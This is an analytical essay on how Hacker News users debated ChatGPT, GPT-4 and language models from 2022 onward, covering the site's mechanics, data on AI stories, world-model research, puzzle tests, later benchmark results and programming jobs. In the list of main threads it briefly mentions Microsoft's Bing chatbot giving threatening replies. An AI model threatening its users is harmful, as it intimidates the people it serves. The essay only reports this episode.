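# How Hacker News received ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the language model boom of 2023

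## Hacker News, the two launches, and how the site's attention changed

Hacker News is a link-sharing and discussion site owned and run by the startup investor Y Combinator. Paul Graham opened it in February 2007 as Startup News and gave it its present name that August. Most of its readers are programmers and startup founders, so many of those who learned of ChatGPT there on 30 November 2022, and of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, could use the new systems the same evening. Over the following year they argued about whether such a model understands anything or only predicts words, how it would affect their own trade, and whether its safety rules could hold.

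### How the site works

On Hacker News, a user submits a link, a question or a piece of text, and others comment under it. The submission and its comments form a thread. Registered users vote submissions up, and the score, in points, measures attention rather than agreement, since people also vote for submissions they want to see criticized.

According to its FAQ, Hacker News ranks stories by dividing their points by a power of their age, so a fresh story with a few dozen votes can sit above an old one with hundreds. Comments rank the same way. A story's position also depends on user flags, anti-abuse software, weights on particular sites or accounts, moderators, and software that demotes overheated discussions. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gave evidence that some stories ranked lower than their votes implied. Because a thread can sink when its users quarrel, a count of top-ranked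 stories about AI will miss some of the most heated discussions.

Users cannot downvote submissions, and they can downvote comments only if they have at least 501 "karma", roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes. Users with at least 30 karma can flag posts. Flags can kill a post, though other users can vouch for it and bring it back. Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, moderated the site throughout the period, and Tom Howard joined him as a public moderator in 2025. The rules allow throwaway accounts for sensitive information, and nobody checks whether a commenter who claims to be a doctor or a compiler engineer is one.

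### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Both products rest on a large language model (LLM), a neural network first trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts it to make the token that actually followed more probable. After this stage, the model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. To build ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series and trained it further on human feedback. Trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI tuned the model to imitate those conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and used the scores to adjust the chatbot over several rounds.

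OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", a fault now called hallucination. It said this was hard to fix because the reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth to check against, and because a more cautious model declined questions it could have answered.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in the same two stages, first on prediction and then with human feedback. The model accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. In the announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted the same day, the company described six months of work on factual accuracy and refusals, drawing partly on what it had learned from ChatGPT's users.

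OpenAI had not expected much from the first launch. According to an account Willison quoted in November 2023, some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the tool reached a million users within five days.

The main threads in the argument over these models include:

- **Early December 2022.** Threads on OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT and on an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had put his daughter's homework question about Thomas Hobbes to it. A blog post of 5 December, *ChatGPT* (2022), linked to both.
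- **December 2022.** A discussion of ChatGPT's imitations of well-known Hacker News members, in which Terretta ran one of the more careful tests.
- **December 2022.** A debate on machine-written comments, with a ruling by dang.
- **February 2023.** Threads on the threatening replies of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.
- **14 March 2023.** *GPT-4*, a link to OpenAI's announcement, which e0m submitted and which stands at 4,091 points.
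- **Spring 2023.** *Generative Agents*, a research paper on simulated characters run by a language model, at 391 points.

For comparison, the two most popular threads on LK-99, the supposed room-temperature superconductor that held the site's attention in the summer of 2023, received 2,408 and 1,690 points, according to *LLM research on Hacker News is drying up* (Castillo, 2026).

### How much of the site was about AI

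Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the firm Fractal, identified the AI stories among the 24,910 that reached Hacker News's top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reported that he counted 39 in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022, 174 in the first quarter of 2023, and 337 in the first half of the third quarter of 2025.

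The doubling over the winter of 2022–23 is large enough to hold even if a good many stories were misclassified. The 2025 figure is less certain. Perkel's sample has about ten stories a day, and the 337 AI stories over 46 days come to more than seven a day. Users in the Hacker News thread on his study counted much lower shares on the thirty-story front page. debesyla found six AI stories, and six again a day later; righthand had counted thirteen the week before. AI stories may well have clustered near the top of the page, but the gap still suggests that Perkel's classifier, a small language model, defined the subject broadly.

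Searching titles for AI terms undercounts AI posts, because many AI projects don't mention AI in the title, while a generous classifier overcounts them. When someone published a keyword count of 21.31% in mid-2025, the Hacker News user rvnx called the filter lazy and said it missed most of the AI posts.

In *How much of HN is AI?*, the security researcher who writes as lcamtuf checked a smaller sample by hand. Among the top five stories for each day of February 2026, only three days had no story about language models. By August, Hacker News users were discussing a follow-up that put AI-related or AI-generated stories at between 50% and 60% of the daily line-up, up from 40% in February. That measure combines stories about AI with stories that a detector judged to be AI-written, so it can't be used to extend Perkel's series.

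Hacker News readers were already interested in neural networks before 2023. Castillo used Anthropic's Claude model to group the hundred most upvoted research preprints of 2019 by topic, and 41% were about deep learning. For 2023 to 2026, the share about language models or AI was 59%.

### ChatGPT or GPT-4?

FAUN.dev()'s *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, a summary of Perkel's work, dates the rise in AI discussion to the release of GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT, and concludes that developers follow tools and ignore hype. The quarterly totals are too coarse to support either claim. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of the last quarter of 2022, so the "before" figure of 89 already includes the first wave of attention to it. GPT-4 came out 18 days before the end of the next quarter, so most of the "after" figure comes from the ten weeks before its release, when ChatGPT was already out and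 the Bing affair took place.

If the rise in AI stories began with GPT-4, the old rate of about one a day would have held until 13 March, accounting for some 70 of the 174. The other 104 would have to fit into the last 18 days of March, at nearly six a day out of roughly ten. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume, and a rise that began in January or February fits the totals more easily. Monthly counts would show when the rise began.

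Finer-grained data exist for stories that linked to AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,195 such stories from May 2022 to May 2024, in 14-day bins. Their number rose after ChatGPT's release, and titles containing "chatgpt" spiked twice, once after ChatGPT's launch and once after GPT-4's. This is the best available evidence that both launches mattered. However, the search terms included "chatgpt", "openai" and "llm" but not "gpt" or "GPT-4", so the count would have missed any project that named only the newer model in its title.

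### Whether users liked what they saw

Perkel also had his classifier label the tone of each AI story at the top of the site. According to FAUN.dev(), 52% were positive over the whole period. The negative share was 27% in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the part of the third that he covered. Gizmodo described the 36% as the highest since ChatGPT's introduction, so the negative share was below 36% in every quarter of 2023, at the height of the boom.

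How informative that is depends on what "negative" means, and Hacker News users questioned the word. Perkel had described as "pretty negative" an essay urging readers not to accept an AI-dominated future as inevitable. The user rising-sky thought the essay was fair and made no very negative claims, and ryandrake complained that even a polite question now counted as negativity. In the same thread, benreesman sensibly defended Perkel as probably using the word the way sentiment analysts do.

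In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach rated nearly 65% of a sample of posts on all subjects as negative, which makes the 42% for AI look mild. But Dubach and Perkel used different models, and the choice of model can apparently reverse the result. The software company Outerbounds, in a study that Anaconda hosts, used the language model Llama 3 70B to analyze about 100,000 threads from January 2020 to June 2023 and found that the site leaned clearly positive.

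Outerbounds took submissions with at least 20 upvotes and more than five comments, gave the model the first 3,000 tokens of each discussion, and asked it to rate the sentiment from 0 to 10. The model never gave a 5, and it gave a 1 to at least one plainly friendly thread. Average sentiment fell modestly over the three and a half years. It would be wrong to attribute this to AI, since the series covers every subject, includes the pandemic, and stops fifteen weeks after GPT-4. Low scores can also reflect sympathy. "International students" is on the list of most "hated" topics because users were sorry about how such students fare.

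Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues did more to check their method. Two of them labelled 385 stories and 385 comments by hand, then compared four models against those labels and kept the best, GPT-4o mini, which scored about 0.76 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Most of the 4,476 comments were neutral, and positive comments outnumbered negative ones throughout the two years. But these comments were replies to posts promoting free software, which people who thought the whole field was a fad had little reason to open. About a fifth of the posters had contributed to the project they were promoting.

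None of this work covers what commenters believed about the models' limits, and tone is a poor proxy for it. In the December 2022 debate on machine-written comments, jerf held that ChatGPT had no understanding of truth and no opinions, but he denied being down on the technology and had several uses in mind for it. Another user, jacquesm, thought the output was already close to what a person might plausibly write and expected it to improve quickly, which alarmed him because of the threat to jobs and the "weaponization" to come. A sentiment model could easily classify jerf as positive and jacquesm as negative, even though jacquesm thought the technology was more capable.

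### What a comment can show

The threads themselves are also an unreliable guide to the site's overall attitude. In June 2026 dang described the site as a "statistical cloud" in which people notice the comments they dislike and give them extra weight, so that each side becomes sure the site is biased against it. In the 2025 thread on Perkel's study, midzer reported that criticising AI brought downvotes, ronsor that praising it did, and jraph that his many comments against AI had done rather well. johnfn disputed dang's account, saying that hostility over AI was different in kind from earlier quarrels about programming languages because it turned into attacks on people's competence. The two claims are compatible, since a reader can misjudge how common an attitude is and still be right that it has grown nastier.

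A single ChatGPT transcript in a thread, impressive or foolish, is also weak evidence of what the model could do. Users noticed within days that people posted their most striking results and seldom tried to find out what had produced them. Terretta, who did try, asked for a moderator's announcement in the style of dang, then in Terretta's own style, then with no username, then without mentioning Hacker News, and got much the same bland courtesy each time. The model had seemed good at imitating dang largely because dang is polite. haldujai replied that the "very accurate and intelligent" results being shared almost never came with such a test, and PebblesRox added that one prompt could get two different answers in two fresh chats.

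The comment may also have been machine-generated. When users asked in December 2022 for a ban on generated comments, dang answered that "they're already banned" and listed rulings going back to March 2019. He had already removed a few accounts that seemed to be flooding threads with such text, though he acknowledged a margin of error. In reply to that ruling, swader999 posted a series of stiff, wordy comments. Other users were immediately suspicious, including one who compared the comments with the account's history. The account insisted that it was a real person with its own thoughts, but its owner soon admitted, "This was all open ai." Readers could therefore recognize ChatGPT's default style in 2022, at least when an account had earlier comments to compare, but it is unknown how many generated comments they missed.

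The ban stayed out of the written guidelines for years. In 2025 dang was still reluctant to add it, partly because the practice was changing fast and partly because he thought users were coping. By that December people were asking whether to forbid replies that merely relay a chatbot's answer, and in March 2026 Hacker News added a rule against "generated comments or AI-edited comments". The thread announcing it, submitted by usefulposter, reached 4,102 points, eleven more than the stored score for GPT-4's launch. dang explained that he meant the ban on AI editing as a kindness, because he had seen people who were worried about their English run a comment through ChatGPT and get flamed for the result.

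In July 2026 dang conceded that enforcing the rule on comments was a separate question from writing it, and submitted articles still had no equivalent rule. Accusations also cause trouble, because calling someone a bot is, as a moderator put it, a new version of an old insult. The threads from the winter of 2022–23 are probably the least affected by AI-generated text, because the tool was new and its prose was easy to recognise. Comments from 2025 and 2026 in which users look back on that winter deserve more suspicion.

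## "Stochastic parrot" and "fancy autocomplete": do the models only predict words?

Critics dismissed ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "fancy autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots". "Fancy autocomplete" likens a language model to the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used "stochastic parrot" for a system that produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning".

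They argued that language pairs form with meaning, and that training text supplies only the form. People in conversation work out what the other person believes and intends, and they do the same with any fluent text, whatever produced it, so readers supply much of the coherence they find in a model's output. Bender and colleagues also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from language tests and found that the models of the time had relied on them.

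"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was mainly about social harm and wasted research effort. It didn't claim any limit on how well models could perform, and even allowed that a large model might "cheat its way through tests" of understanding, so GPT-4's exam results don't refute it. Many commenters who used the slogans wanted a stronger conclusion than the paper's.

### From predicting text to a ceiling

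The slogans ran together three claims: that developers train the model to predict text, that it therefore has no grasp of meaning, and that it therefore can't get past some limit. With the missing steps put in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train the model only to predict the next token.
2. The training text contains words without the things the words refer to.
3. So the model learns which words go together, and nothing about the world.
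4. Solving an unfamiliar problem takes more than knowing which words go together.
5. So the model can't solve unfamiliar problems, however large it gets.

The premise that the models only predict words was already out of date as a description of the products. In the Hacker News thread on GPT-4, astrange pointed out that OpenAI had been training its models on human feedback so that they would answer questions. The correction is fair but limited, because the feedback adjusts a network already trained to predict words.

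Training a model only on text doesn't show that it knows nothing about the world. The training penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the actual next token. Because the penalty depends only on the guess, training can favour any internal method that improves the guesses, including keeping track of the situation the text describes. baq observed that a Markov chain, which picks each word from counts of what followed the last few, also "just generates text", but does it much worse. Since the phrase fits both, it doesn't establish what happens inside the better predictor.

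Another user, red75prime, argued that in a textbook of logic puzzles the most probable continuation of a puzzle is its correct solution, so a model that fails there is not good enough at predicting text. gniv gave an example that suggested otherwise, asking the model to measure three litres with a five-litre jar and a ten-litre jar. This is impossible, because filling, emptying and pouring always leave a multiple of five, but the model listed five steps and presented them as a solution. PeterisP explained that puzzles on the internet nearly always come with solutions, and that people who have no idea don't write a post about it. If so, a model can imitate that text well by giving a confident false solution.

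Both points hold: prediction rewards accuracy where the text is usually accurate, and bluffing where people usually bluff.

The same dispute continued in *Oh My*, a thread submitted by speckx, apparently in 2024. djoldman argued that "LLMs ONLY produce hallucinations" because their training task doesn't require truth. munchler replied that a model trained on largely true text will produce largely true text. swatcoder doubted that anyone could assemble such a collection, which is a serious practical objection. But djoldman's inference still fails, because a method can be fairly accurate without being designed for accuracy.

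### The Othello experiment

In March 2023, d3ckard called GPT-4 applied statistics and denied that it did anything "algorithmically". jakewins replied by citing *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small GPT-type network on the board game Othello, then looked inside it for a representation of the board.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each new disc must trap at least one line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the changing colours of discs all over the board. Li and colleagues gave the network none of this information. Its only input for each game was a list of tokens from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square that a player can fill.

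After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the researchers trained another copy without any game that began on one of the opening squares, which removed a quarter of the possible games, and its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

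To look for the board, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong at least 25% of the time, so the low error rate didn't come from the probe alone.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the change in later layers so that the network couldn't restore the true position from the earlier moves. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is the most important result in the paper because it links the internal board to the moves the network predicted.

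Simple linear probes, which take only weighted sums of the network's activity, had done badly, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported a linear representation in the same network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure (a homomorphism). When a move flips three discs on the board, for example, the same three should flip in the representation. The paper takes the Othello results as further evidence that language models can learn a system's rules as well as memorize patterns.

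Bender and colleagues had argued that a model's text isn't based on "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The lack of a listener may well rule out an intention to communicate, but it doesn't prevent a network from working out the position on a board from a list of moves.

Commenters on Hacker News raised several objections to the experiment, some of which the paper contradicts. thomastjeffery called it "famously misleading", arguing that the network had received a valid series of game states and so already had the model in its data. But the network received moves and had to compute the states. thomastjeffery added that a person who has modelled Othello can plan to win, while a language model only repeats recorded strategies and "does not play games, it plays plays". However, the main training games contained no strategy, and nobody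 trained the network to win, so its failure to plan isn't evidence about what such a network could learn.

The Othello network used GPT's design, but it started from random weights and was not trained on any sentences. RC_ITR was therefore wrong to say that the researchers had fine-tuned a GPT model already trained on text. RC_ITR also proposed asking the network about square "N13" on a larger board, which is impossible because it has no token for N13. The suggestion does show how narrow the result is, since the network learned only about one board of one size.

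wruza made a better objection: a general model loses track early in any non-trivial game. ucha had tried blind chess against ChatGPT and reported that its idea of the board was all wrong. The paper gives some reason to expect this. When Li and colleagues trained the network on about 112,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones, illegal choices rose to 5.17%. If such errors fell independently, the network would get through 60 predictions without one only about 4% of the time, compared with about 99% for the network trained on random games. A general model sees games as a small part of a huge mixture of text, and may never learn any one of them well.

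Enthusiasts overreached too. kromem cited the Othello experiment as though it made reasoning in GPT-4 all but certain. The experiment refutes the claim that prediction can never produce a world model, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 had a good one of any particular subject. Users tried to find that out with puzzles.

### The lion, the goat and the cabbage

In the usual river puzzle, a traveller must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds one of them at a time. The goat can't be left alone with either of the others, so it goes first. Imnimo gave GPT-4 a version with a lion, a goat and a cabbage, in which the lion was the one that couldn't be left with either of the others. GPT-4 still took the goat first, which left the lion with the cabbage. When Imnimo pointed out the mistake, GPT-4 proposed the same plan again.

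The lion has to go first, because the goat and the cabbage may stay together under these rules:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left on the near bank | Left on the far bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | lion | goat, cabbage | nothing |
| 2, back | traveller only | goat, cabbage | lion |
| 3, over | cabbage | goat | lion |
| 4, back | lion | goat | cabbage |
| 5, over | goat | lion | cabbage |
| 6, back | traveller only | lion | goat, cabbage |
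| 7, over | lion | nothing | goat, cabbage |

*The banks show what the boat leaves behind or has yet to join.*

This is the standard solution with the lion in the goat's place. Imnimo suggested two explanations for the failure. Perhaps GPT-4 could reason, but its memory of the famous version interfered. Or perhaps its reasoning was always "smoke and mirrors", memorization that looked like logic.

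gniv tested this by replacing the animals and the cabbage with objects of types C, G and L, and got a correct solution. That favours interference from memory, though only a little. A model that remembered the standard plan and assigned the letters at random would put the right one in the goat's role one time in three. dullcrisp also noticed that the answer ended by explaining how to keep C and G from being alone together, which the rules allowed and which the solution itself involved.

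jcims thought that the model always assumed the goat would eat the cabbage, whatever the rules said. If so, its associations about animals were overriding the instructions. the_af's variant is harder to excuse in this way. It had a vegan wolf and a meat-eating goat, and ChatGPT replied that the wolf, being vegan, wouldn't eat the cabbage. A person might fail to solve that puzzle, but would hardly fail like that.

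Questions about the weight of bricks and feathers also gave mixed results. jsheard reported that the model correctly said a pound of each weighed the same, but then said the same of two pounds of bricks and one pound of feathers. jarenmf found that GPT-4 now got this right. When ldhough swapped the materials, GPT-4 answered that one pound of bricks weighed more than two pounds of feathers. The comparison depends only on the numbers, so an answer that changes with the materials suggests that the old trick question was still influencing the model. jsheard suspected that OpenAI patched embarrassing examples one by one. If so, a correct answer to a famous puzzle would be weak evidence of reasoning.

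silverlake had been altering puzzles since the winter to defeat memorization, and reported that GPT-3 did poorly while GPT-4 solved a few. These are small, informal trials, but they fit an unreliable ability that was improving better than they fit no ability at all.

### Turing completeness and a forecast that can be checked

naasking had a more theoretical answer to d3ckard: transformers, the type of network behind GPT, are Turing complete, meaning that in principle they can carry out any computation. stefl14 called this an incredibly low bar. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, is Turing complete too, and nobody would write modern software in it.

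stefl14 argued that training can't necessarily find everything a network can express. Training uses gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's weights to reduce its error. In stefl14's view, this works where the data vary smoothly but yields only a statistical approximation of algorithms and symbolic mathematics.

The distinction between what a network can express and what gradient descent can find is sound. Othello was already evidence against the claim about symbolic problems. Its rule for flipping discs is a short discrete program, and gradient descent found a model that almost never broke it. But stefl14 also proposed a test. If gradient descent could find such programs, language models would be pushing the boundaries of mathematics and physics, or would at least "have a good go at Chollet's ARC challenge", and in March 2023 they were doing neither.

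By August 2026 the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon had told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% were counterexamples, so a search for odd cases can't explain most of the results. On 20 November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, called arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

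A defender of the "stochastic parrot" label could reply that the models recombine what mathematicians have already written, and would be partly right. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field. He called the solutions "deeply creative", and remarked that mathematicians too are said to reuse a few tricks. This kind of reuse is hard to call haphazard stitching, because the proof fails unless the borrowed idea fits the new problem exactly.

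The ARC puzzles, devised by the researcher François Chollet, show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. stefl14 was writing about the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, scored 91.25% in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before. Contestants built those systems specifically for ARC-AGI-2, so ARC-AGI-3 is more informative about general models. It puts them into small games without stating the rules or the goal.

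The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The setup clearly matters a great deal, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of an earlier model's low score to lost reasoning. But even the standard score is more than "a good go". ARC Prize also observed Astra writing out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and tracking the state of play in its own shorthand, which is close to what stefl14 thought gradient descent couldn't produce.

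Later training methods give some support to a narrower claim, that predicting text would never have been enough by itself. Since 2024 the leading laboratories have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correct answers to problems that a program can check, and have let them write out long reasoning before they answer. This doesn't support stefl14's objection to gradient descent, because reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights by gradients. But it does address a limit that LeanderK had pointed out in the Hacker News thread, that GPT-4 could run only a fixed number of steps before it had to produce output. killerstorm suggested making the model "unroll" its thinking on the page, which developers later trained models to do well.

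A clean test would be to give the problems of 2026 to an equally large model trained only on prediction. Vakde describes a much smaller test in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. He trained a small transformer from scratch to predict the next token of ARC puzzles. The training data included the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, but not the answers. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set, where each puzzle has its own rule, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Next-token prediction can therefore find many of the rules that stefl14 thought it couldn't, at least when the training data are puzzles. It is still unknown how far prediction of ordinary text would get without the later training.

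## What surprised developers, and what they expected for programming

Developers could doubt that ChatGPT understood anything and still find it startling. Some were surprised by what it could do, others more by how easy it was to use or how fast the models were changing. These reactions differ because a tool can be easy to use and improving quickly but still be bad at a particular job.

### A terminal with no computer behind it

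Jonas Degrave's December 2022 blog post *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* is a good example of surprise at what the model could do. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Degrave asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, the window where a user types commands, and to reply only with what the terminal would show. ChatGPT listed some directories. He created a file, and when he opened it, the contents were there. He entered a short program for the first ten prime numbers, and ChatGPT returned the correct ones. Eventually he found ChatGPT's own web page on an imaginary internet, asked the chatbot there questions, and got it to act as a Linux terminal too.

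None of these commands ran. *A VM In An AI* (Hackaday, 2022) called the system an illusion based on what the model contained, and Willison (2022), linking to the post, described the replies to Degrave's web requests as hallucinated. ChatGPT was predicting a terminal's output. The file existed only in the conversation, so ChatGPT "opened" it by repeating text that was already there. Degrave joked that ChatGPT was faster than his laptop because it took ten seconds to answer the prime program, which took his laptop 30 seconds to run. But ChatGPT had skipped the calculation. The first ten primes appear in many texts, so it could reproduce them, and its response time depends on how much text it writes.

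Harder commands revealed differences between ChatGPT's imitation of a computer and a real one. Radford Neal, who tested it on 4 December, had ChatGPT write a small program that printed "ho ho", change every *h* to a *g*, then compile and run it. It correctly printed "go go", which is impressive for a system that had to work out the effect of each step without carrying it out. Earlier in the same session, though, he had asked for the numbers from 7 to 22 that contain a 1, and ChatGPT gave only three of the eleven (11, 17 and 21). Another experimenter asked it to decode a scrambled string with deliberate typos, and it corrected the typos, which a real decoder would have left in.

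Hacker News users argued over whether the nested terminals showed understanding. One insisted that the model must have understood the request to produce this output. Another thought it was working by analogy, because it had seen many examples of what each command prints, and an address containing "openai" and "chat" suggests a chatbot. The analogy explanation fits Neal's mixed results well. The user who proposed it expected GPT-4 to have the same weakness, but admitted they might be wrong.

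The demonstration was also remarkably easy to set up. Degrave's instructions were one paragraph of ordinary English, and anyone could paste them in.

### The b-tree and the open issue

In December 2022 rich_sasha opened the 86-point thread *Discuss HN: Software Careers Post ChatGPT+* by asking what would become of programmers if any layperson could order a program in English. spaceman_2020, who was teaching himself to code, reported that he now asked ChatGPT for the exact function he needed instead of reading documentation. He wrote that it made newcomers like him "way more productive than we have any right to be".

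hansonkd had spent the weekend generating code and had a more demanding test, a b-tree in Python. In a binary search tree, the simpler structure, each node holds one key, with smaller keys to its left and larger ones to its right. Each node of a b-tree can hold many keys. When a node overflows, the program has to split it in two and move the middle key up into the parent, which may then overflow and need splitting as well.

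ChatGPT easily built a binary tree for the Hacker News user hansonkd, but after hours of prompting it still hadn't produced a working b-tree. It left out variables or failed to initialize them, read past the ends of lists, and split nodes incorrectly. One version worked only if the keys arrived in order. This bug is easy to miss because keys in ascending order always go into the rightmost leaf, so a test that uses them doesn't run much of the insertion code. ChatGPT also wrote tests, but some turned out to test almost nothing. hansonkd wouldn't recommend it to anyone without a strong background in computer science.

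The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow had the same problem on a larger scale and temporarily banned ChatGPT answers that month. In its notice, which Willison quoted on 6 December, the site said that users were posting thousands of these answers and that recognizing a bad one often took a detailed read by someone with expertise.

QuadmasterXLII suggested that developers test ChatGPT by using it to try to close the first unresolved issue in one of their own projects. In QuadmasterXLII's experience, ChatGPT solved programming puzzles instantly but couldn't make a download function handle a failed download. In another case, a function crashed on old versions of the version-control program git, which lacked an option for leaving certain files out of a comparison. ChatGPT proposed looking for the option's name in git's help text and comparing everything if it wasn't there. The explanation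 was clear and the code looked elegant, but the check always failed, so the program never left out the files, even on new versions. The project's seven or eight unit tests all passed because none of them covered this.

These are single users' trials of one early model, but in each the model produced faulty code that looked right and passed the available checks. Much of the argument about jobs depended on how much work it would take to find such errors.

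### What programmers expected for their jobs

qualudeheart, after about thirty hours with ChatGPT, compared it to a junior programmer whose work needs checking by someone who knows better. gardenhedge thought this left experienced engineers fairly safe, because they spend much of their time on meetings, planning, design and code review. The point is sound as far as it goes, but it protects only the part of the job that a model can't do, and jhoelzel expected later models to learn the content of the meetings too.

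joshuahedlund compared programmers with truck drivers, who had worried about self-driving vehicles ten years earlier and were now in short supply. He predicted that GPT would reach the limits of pattern matching without getting close to replacing software engineers. steve_adams_86 replied that the two jobs differ in the cost of a mistake. A truck that stops on the road is a serious problem, while a programmer can reject a bad piece of code in seconds. That is a good answer for code that visibly breaks. It doesn't cover hansonkd's b-tree or the git fix, where the errors took real work to find.

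Others agreed that the tool would be useful but disagreed about how it would affect demand for developers. rvz claimed that ChatGPT would cut a team of five juniors and five seniors to two or three seniors, and Xelynega asked for a citation. jstx1 suggested that companies might lay off 30% to 50% of engineers if every engineer became ten times as productive and demand didn't grow to match. pornel replied with the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises total consumption of it, and thought the world might simply want more and better software. dragonwriter pointed out that earlier tools meant to replace developers had needed developers to run them and had increased demand for their skills. That history is evidence against rvz's claim, but the earlier tools needed a programmer to specify every step.

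lordswork asked how anyone would become a senior developer if an AI could do all the work of junior ones. Gigachad expected people to manage, just as most programmers already do without knowing how a processor works. rich_sasha compared programmers to blacksmiths, whose trade had shrunk to a niche while people with different training ran the machines. Neither reply fully answers the question, because somebody still has to check the AI's output. ChatGPT made mistakes constantly, unlike a processor, which makes them so rarely that programmers can ignore it.

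### A second opinion for two dollars

In March 2023 the argument extended to other professions in the Hacker News thread on GPT-4. hooande thought the most important change was the larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. One version of GPT-4 could handle 32,000 tokens, or about 25,000 words, enough for a patient's medical history or the documents in a legal case. A professional could ask it to look for anything they had missed. hooande called this a "Second Opinion machine" and put the cost at several cents.

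geysersam checked the price. At $0.03 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, a full window cost between 32 × $0.03 = $0.96 and 32 × $0.06 = $1.92 to read. (geysersam wrote "cents" but calculated in dollars.) The reply had to fit in the same window, so a long file left room only for a short answer, which added little. Thirty such readings an hour would come to between $29 and $58, and geysersam remarked that one could hire a consultant instead. hooande was therefore wrong about the pennies, but two dollars is still very little beside a doctor's fee. geysersam also doubted that the model would reason as well over 32,000 tokens as over 1,000, which is a better objection because a cheap second opinion that overlooks page 40 may be worse than none.

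light_hue_1 objected on different grounds, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on industrial control rooms. People who use a tool that catches most problems come to rely on it, stop looking carefully, and miss whatever it misses. light_hue_1 concluded that humans can't use such tools without "horrible accidents", which is too strong. If the doctor reaches a diagnosis first and consults the model afterwards, the model can only add a check, at least until the doctor starts to read less carefully in the expectation of help.

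Bainbridge had also worried about training, forty years before lordswork raised the same concern about junior developers. She noted that the people who supervised automated plants had learned their skills by running those plants by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have had the chance.

amelius gave hooande a more immediate reason not to upload the files, which was that clients don't allow it. MagicMoonlight wanted a model that a company could run on its own hardware. qualudeheart, who had compared ChatGPT to a junior programmer in December, expected an open equivalent of GPT-4 in "a few years". dTal had told a friend the previous Wednesday that in ten years everyone would be running these models on their phones. Within days, somebody had Meta's LLaMA model running on one.

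dTal took this as a lesson in underestimating progress, and it was, but LLaMA was a good deal weaker than ChatGPT, as zmmmmm noted in the same thread. The surprise was about how quickly hobbyists could shrink a model once they had its weights. It said less about how soon a phone would match the best systems.

### From alarm to habit

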